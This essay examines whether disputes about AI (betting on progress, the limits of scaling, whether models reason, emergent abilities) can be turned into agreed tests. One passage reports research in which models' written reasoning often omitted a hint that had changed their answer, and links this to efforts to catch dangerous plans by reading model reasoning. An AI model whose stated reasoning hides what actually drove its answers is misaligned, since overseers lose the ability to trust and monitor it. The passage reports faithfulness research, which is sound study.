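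Moll and MacAskill set more careful terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession can't win the bet, and counts only humans in the population in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the first growth estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate. Even with these terms, a year of 12% growth would count as a win for the side that doubts explosive growth.

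Even careful people can remember their own bet differently. Yudkowsky had spoken of an AI able to win gold by the end of 2025, while Christiano was predicting that an AI built before the contest would win it. Christiano explained the difference in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The July result satisfied both versions, but if the first capable system had been finished that autumn, the two might have argued at length about the bet.

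When a bet is decided by an outcome that both sides thought likely, the payment can make the result look more decisive than it is. One bet pays $5,000 if the AI market doesn't crash in 2026, an outcome to which the optimist gave a 96% chance and the pessimist 75%. If there is no crash, the likelihood ratio will be about 1.3, so an observer who started out undecided between them should be only 56% confident in the optimist's view.

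### Betting on catastrophe

Someone who bets on human extinction and wins can't collect. Caplan's solution, explained in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, is for the optimist to pay first. The pessimist can spend the money right away and repays a larger sum only if the world doesn't end. Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan later paid Greg Colburn $250 on the same terms, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

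If Colburn valued money now and money in 2030 equally, he would expect to profit only if he put the chance of the world ending above 50%. But the bet is also a loan, and someone who badly needs cash might take it while thinking extinction quite unlikely. Caplan also has to trust Colburn to pay. Under the bet's narrow wording, the world hasn't ended as long as biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Caplan could win even after a catastrophe that killed most people.

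The two camps would also learn very little from humanity's survival until 2030. Suppose a worried person gives extinction by then a 10% chance and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. Survival would favour the sceptic's view by a likelihood ratio of only 0.999 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for better questions but failed to find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days" on which Yudkowsky could make a very surprising prediction. They settled for a question about the Olympiad, which Christiano thought had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. After the result, one commenter admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

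### Did losing change anyone's mind?

Losing a bet changed at least one bettor's view of the pace of AI. Barnett, who bet on rapid progress against Caplan, had also joined Tamay Besiroglu in betting against rapid progress, on a list of milestones that included test scores in mathematics. They paid before the deadline. The explanation on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives two reasons for the loss: "my AI timelines were simply too long", and careless thinking about the milestones, since extending trends already visible before the bet would have shown that the two were likely to lose.

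Caplan changed his mind about part of the question. After GPT-4 got an A, he concluded that this technology was an exception to his rule about hype, and he became more hopeful that an image model would soon illustrate his next graphic novel. But he also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he still expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. These views are consistent, because an AI can get an A in labour economics without changing how quickly firms reorganise around it.

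## Can the dispute over the limits of scaling be tested?

The bets on exams and medals were about what AI could do by a certain date. People also argue about whether the main way of improving AI will keep working. Scaling means putting more computing power into AI models. Until recently this mostly meant pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, with ever larger models and more text. In 2022 Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and people have argued about the wall ever since. They mean at least four different things by it:

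- the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stops falling as predicted
- the loss keeps falling, but this no longer brings useful new abilities
- developers run out of data or money
- no amount of scaling will produce general intelligence

Public statements often leave it unclear which of these claims the speaker means. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he gave a reason that fits the third claim, comparing data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet. Marcus took the news of that autumn as vindication, while Sam Altman posted "there is no wall" without explaining what he meant. Yann LeCun has mostly argued for the fourth claim. He said in 2025 that making language models bigger wouldn't lead to human-level AI, a view he could hold while accepting every forecast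 of a model's loss. He left Meta that year to build a different kind of system.

The two sides were still far apart in late 2026. Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded that scaling is hitting limits, as Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had called compute scaling "the key to AI progress". The start-up Magic went further in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), saying that pretraining, reinforcement learning and the ability to handle very long texts are enough to build superhuman coding agents.

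### What the formula predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.58 is what a model would get if it always narrowed the next token down to about 13 equally likely options.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted simple curves to how the loss falls as models grow and train for longer. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used a formula that became standard:

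L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers train many models and choose the five constants that best fit the results.

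*Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the original constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens should then have a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(2 × 10¹⁰)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the prediction is

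1.69 + 0.162 + 0.281 = 2.13

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second model needs 100 times as much computing power. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss to 1.91. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by only 0.22, because each roughly halves the distance to E. Diminishing returns therefore follow from the law and don't refute it. The first claim is true only if the loss ends up well above the curve.

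### Forecasting the loss before training

This first claim is almost ideal for a joint test, because developers can write down the loss they expect before they train the model. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes how it predicted the final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was very close. But outsiders saw the forecast only when they saw the result, and OpenAI kept the model's size secret.

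In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, and many users found it only slightly better than cheaper models. Without a published forecast, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model's loss was higher than the scaling curve predicted, which would support the first claim, or had fallen as predicted without helping users much, which would support the second.

Marin, an open project whose engineers work for the non-profit Open Athena, now publishes its forecasts before training. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models that took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations to train. The team fitted a curve to the smaller models and used it to forecast the loss of the largest, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast took 300 times less computing power than the training run and was within 0.2% of the result. For a later model with 129 billion parameters, the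 team registered a loss of 2.252 in advance, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), and the result was slightly better. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the error at under 1%. These errors are small compared with the gains expected from scaling. In the worked example, 1% of the loss is about a tenth of the reduction expected from the second hundredfold increase.

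Marin's largest run, a model with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining in November 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of text prediction, based on runs 300 times smaller. It described the prediction as a lower bound on performance, since the team would keep improving the model during training. The team did change the mix of training data partway through, as Dial recounts in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). Making improvements during training is a sensible way to build a good model, but it makes the run a poor test for a limit to scaling, because a result that matched or beat the forecast might be partly due to the improvements. A result worse than the forecast would still count against the scaling law.

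A joint test therefore needs a fixed recipe, meaning the model's design, training settings and data. Hall says the recipe for the 129-billion-parameter model was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the one for the earlier series. A gain that large could easily hide a flattening curve. The data also matter. Dial notes that one of Marin's models had a lower loss partly because it trained on more code, which is easier to predict than prose.

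The two sides also have to agree on the predicted curve beforehand. Magic published losses for four models labelled by computing budget, from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations. On private code they were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. The last step brought less than half the improvement of the one before. A sceptic could say this shows scaling starting to reach its limit, and an enthusiast could say that curves of this kind always flatten. To decide how much flattening was too much, they would have needed a curve fitted to the first three models before Magic trained the fourth.

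Even a carefully fitted curve becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the range of likely losses widens with distance from the small runs, and that estimating E adds further uncertainty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable. The choice of formula can matter too. Li and Maddison, in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, forecast losses more accurately than the standard formula did for budgets up to 1,000 times larger. Marin's successes are good evidence that a careful team can forecast a loss, but they don't show that any curve fitted to a few small models will be accurate.

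### Abilities, data and money

A model's performance on tasks is harder to predict than its loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted the losses of two models from experiments that used 300 times less computing power, but predicting their average error on a set of tasks took larger experiments, which used only 20 times less. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy on benchmarks for budgets up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below three percentage points. To achieve this, it left out models that scored close to chance, whose accuracy may barely change while the probability they give to the right answers improves steadily, as Marin observed below about 10²¹ operations. This is one reason an ability can seem to appear suddenly.

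A sceptic may also deny that benchmark scores measure the useful abilities in dispute. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. That supports the view that high scores overstate how useful a model is at work. It doesn't show that usefulness has stopped growing, which would require giving the same tasks to older and newer models.

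The effect of running out of data is easier to calculate. In the example above, the model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens had a loss of 2.13. If there were no more text, even an infinitely large model could only reach 1.69 + 0.281, or 1.97. Developers can let a model read the same text several times, but with ordinary methods, larger models then start to memorise it. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues prevented this by raising weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, to about 30 times its usual strength. The loss then kept falling as the models grew. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models trained on repeated data with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. So two camps could jointly test how much a shortage of text would hurt performance. They would still have to agree on whether there is a shortage,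 now that developers also train on AI-written text.

*Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit on AI debt and that financiers doubted the spending could pay off. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its computing spending was growing fourfold a year. It would be simple to bet on whether that growth stops by a certain date. But a halt wouldn't settle the dispute, because sceptics would say that scaling had reached its limit, while enthusiasts would say that it had worked until the money ran out.

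A single success would refute the claim that no amount of scaling will produce general intelligence, but no failure could refute the opposite view, because someone can always propose a larger model. People would also argue about what had caused a success. Marcus has long proposed combining neural networks with symbolic methods such as ordinary computer programs, and in 2025 he argued that models that run code to solve problems had vindicated him. A supporter of scaling could credit the same models' success to scaling.

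### How both sides can claim to be right

The meaning of "scaling" changed during the dispute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more of this training and with more computing power when answering. *AI in 2030* therefore counts computing power for answering as well as for training.

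People who said in 2024 that pretraining was running into limits can point out that developers had to look for other ways to improve their models. But those other ways also used more computing power, so people who said that scaling would continue have a case too. The newer kinds of scaling are harder to test, because they have no common measure like the loss on ordinary text. A reinforcement learning score, for example, depends on which problems the developer chose.

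Broader measures of ability haven't settled the dispute either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and reported in December 2025 that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024 as in the two years before. This is strong evidence that AI progress as a whole had not stalled. But the speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models like o1, so it can't show that pretraining alone would have kept up the pace. A bet on the index would also have to specify the version, because Epoch AI changed its scoring method in November 2026.

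Costs have fallen too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance was falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score typically falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

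Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* adds that open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models. These trends matter a great deal for who can use AI, but they are weak evidence about the limits of scaling, because developers could keep making existing abilities cheaper after they had stopped finding new ones.

### A test that both sides could sign

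The claim about loss is the one that two people could put into a contract now. An open developer such as Marin would have to run the test, because the companies with the largest models don't publish those models' losses.

| Term | What both sides sign |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Average loss per token on a fixed collection of text that nobody published before training began |
| Model | One new model after pretraining only, with its design, training settings, data mix and division into tokens set by a written recipe |
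| Budget | 10²⁵ operations |
| Forecast | A curve fitted to models with the same recipe and at most 1/300 of the budget, published before the run starts |
| The law holds | The loss is at most 1% above the forecast |
| There is a wall | At least half of the predicted improvement over the largest small model fails to appear |
| Anything in between | Neither side wins |
| No result | The run stops early or anyone changes the recipe |

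The budget is about four times what Marin's largest model used, counting only the 23 billion parameters active for each token. The small models would supply the constants for the actual test, but the original constants give approximate figures. With 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss would be 2.07 for the largest of the small models and 1.85 for the big one. The law would hold if the big model's loss were 1.87 or below, and a loss of 1.96 or above would count as a wall.

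The two sides should also agree on what each result would mean. Suppose they give the law a 90% chance of holding in this test if there is no wall nearby, and a 20% chance if there is one, since the wall might lie just beyond this budget. If the law holds, someone who was 70% confident that a wall was nearby should drop to 34%. Suppose they also give a loss of 1.96 or more a 2% chance without a nearby wall and a 60% chance with one. After a loss that high, an enthusiast who was 90% confident that there was no wall nearby should drop to 23%.

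LeCun could sign this and lose without changing his mind about human-level AI. The two sides could add a test of abilities, so that the result also matters to someone who holds the second claim. The sceptic would write a set of new tasks that represent useful work and keep them private. The developer would train one more model with about a seventh of the full budget, and both sides would use it and the smaller models to forecast the big model's average accuracy. Forecasts across that gap in budget have typically missed by up to three points, so a result more than six points below the forecast could count in the sceptic's favour.

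## Can "do models really reason?" be turned into a test?

People who argue about scaling can at least look up a model's loss, but reasoning has no unit. Someone who says that a language model "doesn't really reason" usually means that it recognises a problem as similar to ones in its training data and produces a similar answer. Someone who says that it does reason usually means that it can work out answers it has never seen. They should therefore expect different results from at least five tests:

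| Test | If the model reasons | If it mostly matches patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Change the names and numbers in a familiar problem | The score stays about the same | The score falls |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | The model ignores it | The model tries to use it |
| Make the problem longer | Accuracy declines slowly, as occasional slips add up | Accuracy collapses |
| Set a kind of problem absent from the training data | The model solves some | It solves almost none |
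| Change or remove the model's written reasoning | The answer often changes | The answer usually stays the same |

A model could pass some of these tests and fail others, and a yes-or-no answer to whether it "really" reasons would not describe that result.

### School problems with new numbers

For a while, doubters got their best evidence from the first two tests. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and by 2024 the best models could solve nearly all of them. Researchers at Apple suspected that some of this success came from memory, so *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored about 95% on both the old problems and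 the new ones.

Adding irrelevant sentences lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks some kiwis on each of three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Sentences like this lowered one small model's score by about 65 percentage points, and the score of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by 17.5. The Apple team suggested that current models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating the steps in their training data.

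These results are out of date, since they describe models from 2024. Even then, the large difference between the weakest and strongest models suggested that better training could reduce the weakness. A joint test would also need to include people answering the kiwi question, because some of them would probably subtract the five too.

### Apple's puzzles

A later Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested how models handle longer problems, using four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 8 disks take 255. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with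 another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of red and blue checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

The team compared models that write out a long train of thought with versions of the same models that answer directly. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The direct versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on harder ones, and both scored about zero on the hardest. The reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with 7 or 8 disks, and most failed at river crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size where they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

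Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers.

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the output limit of 64,000 tokens, at roughly 10 tokens per move, is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen had to correct an earlier version of this calculation. But the models were already failing at 8 disks, which take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that models also choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically comes around move 40, and stopping early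 can't explain a wrong move.

Other critics blamed occasional slips, which add up over a long solution. Some arithmetic makes this less likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with 5 disks. Suppose it succeeded 97% of the time over those 31 moves. If a slip were equally likely at every move, its chance of getting through 255 moves would be

0.97^(255/31) = 78%

Nearly all the solutions the model considered for 8 disks were wrong. It did worse as the puzzle grew, although this may only have been because it became less able to keep track of a long list.

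Lawsen's objection about river crossing was correct. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures to solve it against them. They then dropped those sizes but kept their conclusion, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable. They suggest that the models had seen few river crossings of this kind on the web. If so, the failure with three pairs has little to do with length and is evidence about how models handle unfamiliar problems.

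Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen could afford only a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the method is famous, so a model may have memorised the program. They compare writing the program to using software in an integration exam. A working program is good evidence that a model knows the method, but only weak evidence that the model discovered it.

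*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, offered some support to both sides. The researchers asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no answer was long, and the models still struggled at around 8 disks. Output limits therefore explained only part of the failure. In river crossing, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. Crossings that large need a boat that holds at least four people, and Shojaee and colleagues say this makes the puzzle a different and less suitable test of planning.

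### What the two sides could have agreed beforehand

An opponent would probably have raised most of these objections before the study started, but Apple's researchers designed it without one. Lawsen asks that future studies check that every puzzle is solvable, separate reasoning from limits on output, accept more than one form of answer, and measure difficulty by more than the number of moves.

An agreed version might begin with a newly invented puzzle, so that no model could have memorized its solution. An ordinary search program would confirm that the puzzle can be solved at every size. The two sides would fix the number of attempts and keep the longest answer far below the token limit. They would ask for a list of moves in one round and a program in another, and report the scores separately. Some people would attempt the same puzzles with pencil and paper. Before testing the long puzzles,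 the two sides would use the scores on short ones to forecast how often a model that makes errors at a constant rate should solve the long ones.

They would also have to agree in advance on what each result would mean. If the model solved the long puzzles about as often as forecast, the doubter would give up the claim that the model's reasoning collapses as puzzles get longer. If it could neither list the moves nor write a working program, the enthusiast would concede that it hadn't found a general method. If it wrote a working program but couldn't list the moves, both would agree that it can find a method but can't reliably carry it out. The models did roughly this last thing on the Tower of Hanoi in 2025, and each side took it as support for its own view because nobody had said beforehand how to interpret it.

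### A test that a sceptic announced in advance

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher who had long doubted that larger language models would become generally intelligent, published a test he expected them to do badly on. The test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers help little. Chollet wrote at the time that a program with human-level scores could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

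His expectation held for about five years. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called the jump a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. This was a real concession, but a few weeks later he read less into a high score than he had in 2019. He described the same test as the simplest possible check for fluid intelligence, and wrote that passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but showed very little about how much.

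Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The winning score in that year's competition was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026, and the best scored 91.25%.

The third version of the foundation's test puts the model in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of them. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

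ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other uses an adapter for OpenAI's own system, which carries the model's hidden reasoning over between requests and condenses long histories. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) gives the doubter's interpretation. An enthusiast can reply that people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Each side is disputing an auxiliary assumption, and a contract would have had to name the setup. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

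This time the sceptics didn't change their claim when the scores rose. Before models did well on ARC-AGI-3, Lukas Donkers, one of its game developers, had said that beating it wouldn't mean that AGI had arrived, but that AGI couldn't have arrived while it remained unsolved (quoted in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*). Such a test is legitimate, but failing it is much stronger evidence than passing it, so a pass would do little to weaken the position of the sceptics who announced it. Suppose an AGI would pass with probability 0.99 and a system that falls short of AGI with probability 0.5. Someone who is 50% confident that a system is an AGI should then drop to 2% if it fails but rise only to 66% if it passes.

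Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He also felt vindicated because Astra wrote down the rules of the games in a compact symbolic shorthand. Models that run code had made him feel the same way.

The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will test the ability to invent new ideas. In December 2024, Chollet said AGI will be here once nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If the new tasks require ideas that most people couldn't come up with either, a low score won't show, by that criterion, that AGI hasn't arrived.

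### What the mathematics of 2026 settles

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

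This settles part of the dispute about unfamiliar problems. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data. Doubters who held that models can only reproduce solutions they have seen were wrong. Doubters can still argue that Claude may have combined known methods in a new way, since its training data contain an enormous amount of mathematics. But mathematicians do that too, so it is a poor reason to deny that Claude reasoned.

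Alpöge's part in the work makes it harder to tell how much Claude could do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Testing whether a model can reason without a mathematician's guidance would require a different experiment.

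The proof is also relevant to the claim about length, because its argument stays valid over 17 million lines. But Lean rejects invalid steps, so a model working with it can find its mistakes and try again, whereas the models Apple tested had no checker. The proof therefore shows that a model with a checker can sustain very long arguments, but not how long an argument a model can sustain alone.

The proof doesn't directly test how models handle changed numbers or irrelevant sentences. It also doesn't show that a model's ordinary written reasoning produces its answers, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. It may not help people understand the result either. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It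 Will Change Everything*).

### Performance and competence

GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but its first scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple games, were low enough to puzzle its developers. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that OpenAI raised the score by letting the model retain its reasoning and condense its history.

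In such cases, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows how to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion, when they may be tired, distracted or short of memory. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in the 1960s to explain why people who know their language still make mistakes in speech. Someone who understands long multiplication will often make mistakes when multiplying two ten-digit numbers without paper. A person can also perform well without competence, for instance by memorising the answers.

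We can therefore learn more from one success than from one failure. If a model proves an open conjecture without being given the proof, it must have had the ability to contribute what it did. A failure could come from a lack of ability or from the conditions of the test. But enthusiasts can abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on the test conditions, which would make their view impossible to refute.

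To prevent that, the enthusiast should name the condition holding the model back, and both sides should then remove it. OpenAI blamed lost memory for its score on ARC-AGI-3, and restoring the memory tripled the score, which supports the excuse. Critics of Apple blamed the models' failures on long answers, but when researchers asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution in short pieces, the models still had trouble at around 8 disks, which counts against the excuse, at least for those models.

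### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model's written reasoning could be how it reaches an answer, or a plausible story for an answer it reached some other way. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Faithfulness matters beyond the argument about the word "reason" because people hope to catch dangerous plans by reading what models write.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

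Written reasoning can still be useful. On Apple's puzzles of medium difficulty, models that reasoned in writing did better than versions of the same models that answered directly, so the writing, or at least the extra computing that goes with it, helped. Researchers can separate these explanations by inserting an error halfway through the reasoning, or replacing the rest with meaningless filler, and seeing whether the answer changes. The two sides could agree on that test today for any model whose reasoning they can edit. The result will probably depend on the problem, because a model can add two small numbers without writing anything down.

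A doubter who treats unfaithful reasoning as proof that a model doesn't reason would need to explain why the same standard doesn't rule out reasoning in people. In a well-known 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often confidently explain their choices but leave out what influenced them.

### The dispute over the word

Even if the two sides ran all five tests and agreed on every result, they might still disagree about whether the model reasons. Banning the disputed word, as Chalmers suggests, would show whether they disagree about anything else. One side may use "reasoning" to mean reliably reaching correct conclusions on unfamiliar problems, which the tests can check, while the other may also require that the system understand what it is doing.

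The second meaning of "really reason" can't be turned into a test, and one of Apple's own arguments illustrates why. In defending their decision to forbid programs and other tools, Shojaee and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle says that he understands nothing. Because the thought experiment assumes the answers are equally good, no puzzle could distinguish the man from someone who understands. People who mean this by "really reason" are asking a question in the philosophy of mind, and a higher score on ARC-AGI gives them no reason to change their answer.

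## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or does the measurement make it look so?

Experiments can test whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, though no test can settle Searle's question about understanding. Of the disputes about advanced AI, the one over sudden abilities has probably come closest to being settled by experiment. Researchers on opposing sides never designed a study together, but they tested one another's explanations in separate papers and now agree on a good deal. The question matters partly because some people fear that a dangerous ability could appear in a new model without warning.

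### The tasks that looked sudden

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

They gave eight main examples. In each, a model reads an instruction or a few solved problems and then has to do the task itself. Four came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many researchers: arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. The others included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On each task, models of very different sizes did no better than guessing, but a larger one did much better. GPT-3 scored close to zero on the arithmetic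 until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion.

Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with three times as many parameters and none of the major design changes they had suggested.

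Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own claim, which is that many small improvements can look like one jump if a scorer accepts only an exact match. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the right answers was already falling at sizes where the scores were still near chance. But they thought strict scoring explained only part of what they saw. Some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tasks, where an answer can't be partly right, and they couldn't predict from the loss at what size a score would start to rise.

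### How steady gains can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a theory they could test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
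|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Models improve steadily with size when scored by how many tokens they get wrong. When only perfect answers earn marks, the same models seem to go from being unable to do the task to usually succeeding within a few sizes. The formula assumes that a model's mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't really true, but it gives curves much like the published ones.

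Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. On 100 questions, the model in the top row has a 91% chance of getting none right, so it will probably seem to have no ability. Gaps in model size have a similar effect. Outsiders could use only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so any improvement between those two sizes would look like a single step.

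Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers added many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact matches. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. Both measures scored the same outputs, so the jump in this case came from the scoring.

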